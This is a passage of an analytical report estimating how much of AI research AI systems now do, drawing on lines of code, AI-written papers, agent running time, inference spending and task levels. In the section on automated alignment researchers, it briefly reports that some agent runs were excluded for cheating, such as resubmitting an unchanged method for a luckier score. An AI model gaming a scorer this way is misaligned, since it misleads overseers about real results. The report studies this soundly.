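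The public evidence closest to AI research comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their detection methods matched no pull requests, with the three quarters up to mid-2026, when 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI use. They call this figure a lower bound, and their data suggest that the true share is much higher. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. The increase was only slightly larger, at 202%, among those with evidence of AI use, so many of the contributors without traces were presumably using AI as well.

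### Eight times as many lines

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll, its research staff's median estimate of their own gain was half as large.

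Together, the eightfold rise and the 80% share suggest that AI gained its majority mainly by adding code, with a much smaller fall, if any, in what people write. Suppose the typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, and merges 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, 160 remain, which is more than she merged in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, 80 remain. The comparison is rough because some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated.

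Some of the added code is work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, because nobody was going to spend four years on them.

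Lines are a poor unit of value in other ways. An engineer who replaces 500 clumsy lines with 50 good ones has improved the program but gets credit for only 50. Code that someone soon rewrites counts twice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from a study of about 110,000 pull requests (Pandita, Devanbu, Izadi and co-authors, 2026) that people revise agents' code more than other code. Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

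### From lines to releases

One way to check whether lines of code overstate AI's contribution is to count a later output, such as finished software. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its coding tools.

The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed. They chose controls from a year earlier because many people use AI without leaving a trace, so a control group from the same year would include hidden users. Each control also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy. As a check, the economists ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

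The combined effect of three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) was an estimated increase of 180% in commits and 30% in releases, which are finished versions of a program. The table's middle column gives each output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. The last column converts that multiple into the share of output that wouldn't exist without AI, so 2.8 becomes 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%.

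| Output | Multiple | Part that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

The last column repeats the before-and-after comparison, which is the most favorable to AI. AI passes one half for pull requests and everything before them, but even by this measure, and for the same developers, it falls well short for projects and releases.

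Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort at the new stage, such as reviewing and integrating code. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the effort stays fixed, the new stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which the new stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily more code can make up for a shortage of effort. If σ is zero, it can't do so at all. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ at one half, eight times as much code raises the next stage's output by 26%, and unlimited code would raise it barely more.

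Real developers can respond by spending less time writing code and more on the later stages, which the formula leaves out. The data cover only public projects, and the estimate for releases is based on the minority of developers who had published one shortly before adopting the tool. One release may also contain far more than another. Still, a count of apps in four online stores showed a similar pattern. The number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

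### A company where AI writes 90% of the changes

He and colleagues had access to the internal records of a whole company. No AI laboratory has given outsiders such access. The company sells business software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

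The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and their share rose from almost nothing to about 90% over this period. Monthly pull requests per active developer increased by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

To find out how much of that was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% as soon as developers started using the tools, and the rest of the gain built up as they used them more. Because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, the researchers are more confident that there was a gain than about its size.

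A factor of 1.46 means developers would have produced about two thirds as many pull requests without AI. So although AI wrote 90% of the changes, only about a third of them depended on it. Even if AI caused the whole rise to 2.09, the share that depended on it would be 52%.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Counting pull requests therefore probably understates the growth in code, though the researchers note that none of their checks measure the value of the added code. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically distinguishable from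 zero.

An AI laboratory might gain more than this company, because its staff know the tools well and get new models first, and much of its code is recent. It might also gain less, because its progress depends on experiments as well as software. The company's records don't show which is more likely, but they do show that AI can write 90% of the code and still bring quite a modest gain.

### After one half

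AI almost certainly writes most of the merged code at Anthropic. The figure is the company's own, but the known faults in the attribution mostly understate Claude's share, and the figure would have to be about thirty percentage points too high for the true share to be half or less. So agents can now produce very large quantities of code that passes a leading laboratory's tests and review.

Even if AI writes most of a laboratory's code, it may not contribute more than people to the research. Cotra's parity test depends on how much progress would slow without the people, which the share of lines doesn't measure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of what people still contribute. A model listed the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged who had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions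 about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Most of these users weren't AI researchers, and the sample leaves out agents running without a person in the session. But a laboratory could get more than 80% of its code from AI and still come to a halt without its staff, as Cotra expected in 2026.

The share of code written by AI is also becoming less informative as it approaches 100%. Compilers have written nearly all machine instructions for decades, and nobody tracks that percentage any more. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to spend their time on review, which it says is already a bottleneck. The share would then be 100% regardless of how many experiments people still chose.

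## The share of research papers written by AI

A paper is closer to a unit of research than a line of code is, because it usually contains a question, a method and a result. But people who say that AI "wrote" a paper may mean that it wrote the text, carried out the research, or was listed as an author.

A paper may list only a human author even when AI did most of the labour. Carlo Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, directed an AI agent to find out whether agents had changed the number of papers on arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. The agent fetched the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would have taken him at least a week without it. He chose the questions, exchanged about 60 messages with the agent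 and reviewed the results. He is the paper's only listed author.

### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

Many authors don't disclose their use of AI, so researchers look for words that language models overuse. Two families of estimates rest on the same arithmetic. Let h be the fraction of human-written papers that contain a certain word, m the fraction of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and q the fraction of all current papers that do. If a share β (beta) of papers had help from AI, then

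q = (1 − β)h + βm, which gives β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Anyone can count q, and the trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives a reasonable estimate of h. But m is hard to estimate because nobody knows which papers were written with AI's help.

Weixin Liang and colleagues estimate m by having a language model produce text and counting the words in it. Their β is the share of sentences that AI substantially modified. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), describes how they checked the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the model and prompt they use. Liang's group estimated a share of 18% for computer-science abstracts in early 2024, while another group got 35% with the same approach and data.

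Dmitry Kobak and colleagues avoid estimating m by using the gap q − h as a minimum for β, which works because m can't be more than 1. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used this method and found that at least 20% of abstracts in computational fields were written with help from AI.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tightens the previous estimate from Kobak's group. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. Setting m to 1 gives a minimum AI-assisted share of 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If only 80% of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", the share is 0.17 / 0.47, or 36%. For a closer estimate, the researchers count papers that contain at least one of a large set of such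 words. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, so m is close to 1. This gives an estimate for December 2025 of 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

These figures count any detectable help from AI, including corrections to the author's English, and much of the help seems to be with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 and 72% of papers from elsewhere. In passages of equal length, they found AI's influence about twice as often in discussion sections as in methods sections.

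The estimates will also become less reliable as vocabulary changes. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million papers. "Delve", the best-known sign of AI text, was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The shifts in vocabulary were largest in computer science. People may also pick up words common in AI text from reading them, or avoid those words so that their writing doesn't look AI-generated, and either would distort h.

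### Judging single papers

Word frequencies can be used to estimate the share of AI text in a large collection of papers, but they can't show whether AI wrote a particular paper. Conferences check individual papers with classifiers, which are programs trained to tell AI text from human text. The chairs of one track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used a classifier from the company Pangram to check position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment (NeurIPS, 2026). The program divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

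| Papers | At least half of windows flagged | All windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS dataset and evaluation papers, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS dataset and evaluation papers, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT (a conference on AI and society), 2022 | 0% | 0% |

The 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so they serve as a check for false positives. The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. In their own tests on ten passages, Pangram flagged none that a language model had only proofread or lightly edited.

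A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, because a few AI sentences can be enough to flag a whole window. When the chairs reran the test with windows of about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter windows miss more AI text, so the true share is probably between the two. The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, for breaking a rule that people must substantially write the text themselves.

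Error rates also depend on how people use AI. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of human-written reviews that AI had polished. Most of those reviews fit in one window. At that rate, a polished paper of 20 windows would average 0.6 false flags, and would almost never have ten if the errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because all 20 windows share one author's style.

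Classifiers agree fairly well on whether AI was involved, but not on how much of the writing it did. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two of them on reviews from ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. Pangram's model classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and another 32% as human text refined by AI. The other classifier's figures were 5% and 61%.

Trends in detection rates can also be misleading. *MELD* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 47% of texts in arXiv's AI category in January 2026 but only 30% in June. It seems unlikely that AI researchers wrote less with AI over those months, so newer models may write in a way that the detector doesn't recognise.

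If any amount of help counts, AI now very probably helps write more than half of computer science papers, as it does in biomedicine. The share of papers in which AI wrote most of the text varies by venue. At NeurIPS 2026, the classifier's default setting put most position papers in this group, but not most dataset papers. Of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in autumn 2025, Pangram found that only 9% had more than 50% AI text.

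### Papers that list AI as an author

AI's share of research papers would be close to zero if measured by official author lists. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues note in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that journals and conferences prohibit AI co-authors. The usual reason is that an author must be able to answer for a paper's errors, which a program can't do. Under these rules, the official count would stay near zero even if AI did all of the research. If publishers dropped the rules, the count could rise suddenly with no change in who does the work.

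The NeurIPS position-paper track requires people to write the paper but allows them to use AI tools in the research behind it. An agent could therefore do all of the research for a compliant submission, and counting AI-written text or AI authors would miss its contribution.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, as the first venue both to allow and to require AI authorship. All 48 accepted papers listed an AI model as first author. That 100% share doesn't show how much of the research AI did, just as a share of zero doesn't at venues that ban AI authors.

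Author lists may still provide indirect evidence of agent use. Contaldi found that mathematicians posted 70% more single-author papers in January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but only 33% more papers with several authors. Condensed-matter physics had a similar shift, while experimental particle physics, with its large collaborations, did not. People using agents for work they once shared with colleagues or students could explain the shift, but this is only plausible because the submission records don't show who used an agent.

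### Papers whose research AI carried out

The most important count for the contribution threshold is the number of papers whose research AI carried out. Nobody has a figure for the whole field, because readers can't tell from a finished paper who had the idea or ran the experiments. The available evidence comes from trials of what AI can do.

The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners. Lu, Lu and colleagues describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). The system proposes ideas within a given area of machine learning and discards any that are too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments in stages, starting each stage from the best result of the one before. Finally, it writes the paper, searches for references and reviews its own manuscript.

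The researchers submitted three of the AI system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

This shows that AI can take a modest paper from idea to manuscript, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one in three is not the system's unaided success rate.

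Agents4Science gives a broader sample of 253 complete submissions, whose authors reported AI's share of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. By their estimates, AI did more than half of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, and at least 95% at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers.

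AI's share passed one half in this count of research papers, but only because the organisers had asked for papers led by AI. Judging by the acceptance figures, human involvement seems to have improved the work, though another possible explanation is that better researchers chose to stay more involved. People did relatively more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design. In more than half of the submissions, an automated check flagged at least one reference as possibly invented.

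### Two unpublished questions

Peer reviewers spend a few hours on a paper and may know little about its exact subject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" to get a more expert judgment. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't find the answer online. They then asked people who wrote the original paper, and had spent months on the question, to grade the agent's attempt.

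The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and processors for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts.

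The graders rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, debugging and hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. In one run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

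Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers openly say they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain the result. They plan to test newer models, which could well do better. Twelve collaborators who made predictions beforehand gave the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, but most expected the agents to get stuck on the engineering.

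### When the agents have a score to improve

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated alignment researchers, agents that Anthropic researchers and a colleague at Berkeley built to look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of a model. The agents worked on ten such behaviours, including deception and flattery, with five agents working in parallel on each for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the scores. A separate program scored each trained model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

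The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in noisy tests. Of 1,601 agent runs, the team excluded 2.4% for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

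A second experiment is more informative about what people add. The team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs that started from human ideas did no better, so a researcher's suggestion of where to start may help little with this kind of problem. But people had still chosen the behaviours, the tests and the rules, and those choices were much of what the agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves.

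### What a count of papers leaves out

In the Anthropic project, agents wrote a short paper on each method before trying it. They produced roughly 1,500 papers, based on about 150 scored methods for each of ten behaviours. The project's only public paper has three human authors. AI's share of the project's papers is therefore nearly 100% if all of them count, or zero if only the public one does.

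AI has made papers so easy to produce that their number is a poor measure of research. ArXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Contaldi found that the number of papers outside computer science had been 17% above its earlier trend since December 2025, soon after companies released agents that could work alone for long periods. Mathematics submissions doubled in a year, but nobody yet knows whether the number of worthwhile theorems doubled too.

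AI research itself shows no such jump. Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew by 47% a year from 2022 to 2025 and stayed close to that trend in 2026. Agents may not yet be doing much AI research. But the trend was already steep, and AI experiments need processors as well as working time, so the supply of processors could limit the number of papers even if agents did most of the work on each one.

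*Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that the ICLR 2026 submissions with the highest shares of AI text were mostly rejected. AI's share of accepted papers could therefore be much lower than its share of submissions. The rejections don't show that AI made the papers worse, since people with weak results may rely more on AI.

Acceptance is an unreliable measure of a paper's value. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The large number of submissions makes careful review even harder. 404 Media reported that arXiv has restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that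 arXiv has also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Since October 2026, each submitter may post only two new papers a month.

Conferences are also turning to AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which AI reviews cost less than $1 a paper and survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria. But when three models scored the same Agents4Science submissions from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. A conference that relied on one model could accept many more or many fewer AI papers depending on which model it chose.

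Counts of papers leave out much of the frontier research at leading laboratories, which keep it secret from competitors. This is the most serious omission for anyone interested in the contribution threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this. Outsiders would have had no way to count this contribution if OpenAI hadn't advertised it.

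AI's share of this hidden work could be higher than its share of published research, because the laboratories have the best agents and many of their problems have a score to improve. It could be lower if progress depends mainly on open-ended questions like those in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is work on each kind of problem.

### Weighting papers by their influence

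Weighting each paper by how much other researchers use it, as measured by citations, improves on a simple count because even many papers that nobody reads would hardly affect the result. Suppose AI writes 90 papers that receive 2 citations each, while people write 10 that receive 100 each. AI has written 90% of the papers but received only 180 of the 1,180 citations, or 15%.

Citations take years to accumulate, however, and AI's abilities change within months. AI also now helps choose which papers are cited. The AI Scientist, for example, searches for references over 20 rounds. If agents tend to cite papers written by other agents, AI's weighted share will rise without any gain in usefulness. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated that papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 references to works that don't exist, and described this as very likely an underestimate.

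Adoption in later models would be a better weight than citations. A laboratory about to spend heavily on a training run has good reason to drop a method that doesn't work, however many people cite it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, weighting by adoption would give Muon far more credit than the changes that produced 1% gains.

But laboratories rarely publish the full list of methods behind a new model, so only they could calculate this weight for their own work. They would still need a rule for sharing credit when an agent refines a person's idea. Adoption also takes time, because a laboratory has to test a method at larger scales and then wait for the next big training run to use it. If AI's methods came to account for more than half of the gains, this measure would probably not show it until at least one generation of models later.

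## The share of working time and spending

A laboratory can log how long each of its agents runs and compare the total with the hours its staff work, without waiting for papers or new models. This is another measure of the share of effort, but it includes work that produces no code, such as watching a training run for signs of failure.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of coding agents in the company's research organisation with human working time, counting every eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. It reports that the agents' total was below the human total before June 2026. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

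*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) calculates that this amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday. The agents' share of all hours was therefore 24.8 / (24.8 + 8), or about 76%. By this count, OpenAI passed the contribution threshold in the summer of 2026, and the agents' share rose from under half to about three quarters within a few months.

A ratio of 3.1 to 1 is modest, because an agent can run day and night. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents ran for about 124 hours a week per employee. One agent running about three quarters of the time would match that. Agents' share of working time reached one half once they ran for 40 hours a week per employee.

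The total appears to include subagents, which are agents that other agents start. OpenAI mentions them only when describing how many agents its researchers run at once, but Jungco takes the 3.1 to include them too. The total leaves out some agent use that OpenAI's tracking misses. The human count includes everyone in the research organisation, even managers and people who build infrastructure. These details could change the ratio somewhat, but it would have to be about three times too high for the agents' share to be one half or less.

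OpenAI's figure for October is higher but uses a different unit. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. Calendar days include weekends, so for someone who works five days a week, this is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, or 89% of all hours worked by agents and people combined. The same conversion gives about 0.7 for May, which fits OpenAI's statement that agents were still behind people before June.

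### What an agent does with an hour

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the August ratio as more than three days of "research output" from agents for every day that people work. But OpenAI measured how long agents ran, which can differ greatly from how much they achieved. Jungco makes this distinction and notes that the figure doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity.

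Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent starts five subagents, each spends two hours trying a different fix, and one of the fixes works. The log shows at least ten agent-hours, though only two of them produced the fix. An engineer might have found it in half an hour or needed a week. Another agent that watches a training run overnight could log twelve hours for a few minutes of reading, since OpenAI doesn't say in the September report whether it counts the time an agent spends waiting.

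Failed work counts as much as successful work. Agents in the shadow evaluations had six days for each question, which is equal to 18 eight-hour workdays if they worked around the clock. In OpenAI's unit, each rejected paper could therefore count for as much as 18 days of a researcher's work.

Running time can also understate what agents do. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast without changing anything else, they would do the same work in 12.4 hours instead of 24.8. Their share of all hours would drop from 76% to 61%, even though the laboratory would get its results sooner.

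Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, avoids the problem of speed but not the others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* (2026) reports that "output", presumably measured in tokens, rose 124-fold for OpenAI's typical research employee between December and the summer. OpenAI doesn't claim a comparable gain in research. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit everything else.

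### Anthropic's count of agents

Another possible measure is the number of agents working at once. Anthropic has reportedly had about 30,000. To turn that into a share of working time, one would need to know how long the number stays that high and how many people work alongside the agents.

If 30,000 agents ran continuously, they would log as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. If 30,000 ran for one hour a day and almost none ran the rest of the time, they would log as many hours as 5,250 people. The count is good evidence that Anthropic uses agents on a very large scale, but it is an even worse measure of their contribution than running time.

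### Weighting by money

Money is a more natural unit than hours for comparing such different workers, because a laboratory wouldn't knowingly pay as much for an agent that waits all night as for an engineer who works all night. If the laboratory spends on agents and people until another dollar on either would add equally to its research, prices reflect what each adds at the margin. This can differ a lot from what each contributes in total, as in the apple tree example.

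Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, as one of a larger set of metrics:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and everything else. The capital share of this spending is expected to rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. Companies could calculate this share easily because they already track these costs for their budgets and taxes.

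The capital share can mislead because compute costs include training runs and experiments as well as agents. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on staff, $400 million on training and experiments, and nothing on agents. Its capital share is 80%, so it has passed one half without using any agents. If it then spends $50 million on agents, the share rises only to 82%, although the agents may have changed how everyone there works.

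Chan and colleagues acknowledge that larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, and waste could all raise the capital share. They suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of compute by use, which would separate inference (running finished models) from training. They also mention a broader version by Trammell that covers human labour throughout the supply chain, to measure how far AI research could sustain itself without people. AI's share would presumably be much lower by that standard, since people still build the chips and data centres.

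### An example with OpenAI's figures

A narrower measure leaves out training and experiments, and compares the cost of running agents with the cost of employing people:

AI's share = agent inference / (agent inference + labour)

According to figures published by OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If we assume that each researcher's labour costs $2,000 a day, or $500,000 a year for 250 working days, AI's share of the combined spending is 600 / 2,600, or about 23%, for the median researcher and 7,000 / 9,000, or about 78%, at the 90th percentile.

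The amounts have grown quickly. Willison's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median rose from close to zero in February to about $50 in April and about $150 in June. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September and October figures from OpenAI's second report. For Epoch AI, Emberson fitted a trend to the data and reported the result in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

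| | Inference per day | AI's share if labour costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, mid-August | $600 | 23% |
| Median researcher, September | $1,500 | 43% |
| Median researcher, October | $2,400 | 55% |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | 78% |
| 90th percentile, September | $11,000 | 85% |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | 92% |

With these assumptions, AI's share of spending for the median researcher passed one half between September and October, a few months after agents' share of working hours did. But the date depends heavily on the assumed cost of labour. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day, AI's share was only 38% in October, and if a researcher costs $1,000 a day, it had reached 60% by September.

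None of the rows gives AI's share for the whole organisation. Calculating that requires mean usage, which heavy users can pull far above the median. If nine researchers each used $600 of AI a day and the tenth used $7,000, the total would be $12,400. With $20,000 of labour for all ten, AI's share of the combined spending would be 38%, even though it was 23% for nine of them. OpenAI's researchers have many more than two levels of usage, so its overall share could be well above the median researcher's.

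The dollar amounts are also list prices, which are what a customer would pay for the same use. Mink notes in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI doesn't disclose what the inference costs it. If it costs a third of the list price, the median researcher's share in October falls from 55% to 29%. List prices may still be the right ones to use when computing power is scarce, because OpenAI can't sell the computing power it gives its own agents.

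### Falling prices

Price changes can also make this measure misleading, because AI's share of spending can fall while its contribution rises. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped improve the software that runs its models for customers, which cut the cost of serving the models by 20%. Other changes to the software made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient.

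If a 20% cut reached list prices in full, the October median would fall from $2,400 to $1,920 for the same work. AI's share would drop from 55% to 49%, back below half, partly because of useful engineering that AI itself had done.

When the price per token falls, AI's share of spending can fall even as AI contributes more. Suppose the price halves and researchers respond by giving agents 50% more work of the same kind. Spending on AI falls from $2,400 to $1,800, and AI's share falls to 47%. The share rises only if use grows faster than the price falls. At OpenAI, use has grown fast enough that spending at list prices has kept rising, but this may not continue. Once agents were doing all the work researchers could think of giving them, cheaper tokens would reduce AI's share.

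A price increase can also raise AI's share with no change in what the agents do. If a chip shortage doubled the price of inference and researchers used as much as before, the October median would become $4,800 and AI's share would rise to 71%.

### What researchers would give up for their agents

OpenAI also surveyed its staff about what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. According to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel to OpenAI's first report, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the report, puts the number of respondents at 101.

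This question comes closer to Cotra's parity test than hours or spending do, because it measures the loss of agents and the loss of people in the same terms. A team of ten with the median view would give up four colleagues to keep its agents, but not five, so it values the agents at much less than the whole team. It would presumably give up its least essential members first, so the agents may be worth less than 40% of what its people contribute.

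The answers also suggest that list prices overstate what agents are worth to OpenAI's research. At the assumed $2,000 a day each, the four colleagues cost $8,000 a day. If all ten researchers used the median amount of inference in October, their agents would cost $24,000 a day at list prices, three times as much. Part of the gap may be because good researchers are worth much more than they cost. The question was also about *frontier* agents, so some respondents may have assumed that they could fall back on older ones and valued only the latest improvements. And people may be poor judges of a trade they have never had to make, especially when the colleagues they would lose are hypothetical.

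## The share of research tasks that AI leads

Another approach is to list the tasks that make up AI research and ask how much of each one AI does. This still measures effort, but by task rather than by hours, tokens or dollars, which don't show whether an agent chose an experiment or only monitored it.

### Epoch AI's phases and levels

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes such a list. O\*NET is a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI could affect. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

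Epoch AI drew up more than sixty narrower tasks and grouped them into six phases. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* lists these phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The run phase, for example, might start with a finished benchmark and the software around it, and end with a set of results. It includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of processors working, and keeping the service to customers stable.

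The researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. Anthropic later used the same scale, with levels labelled AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
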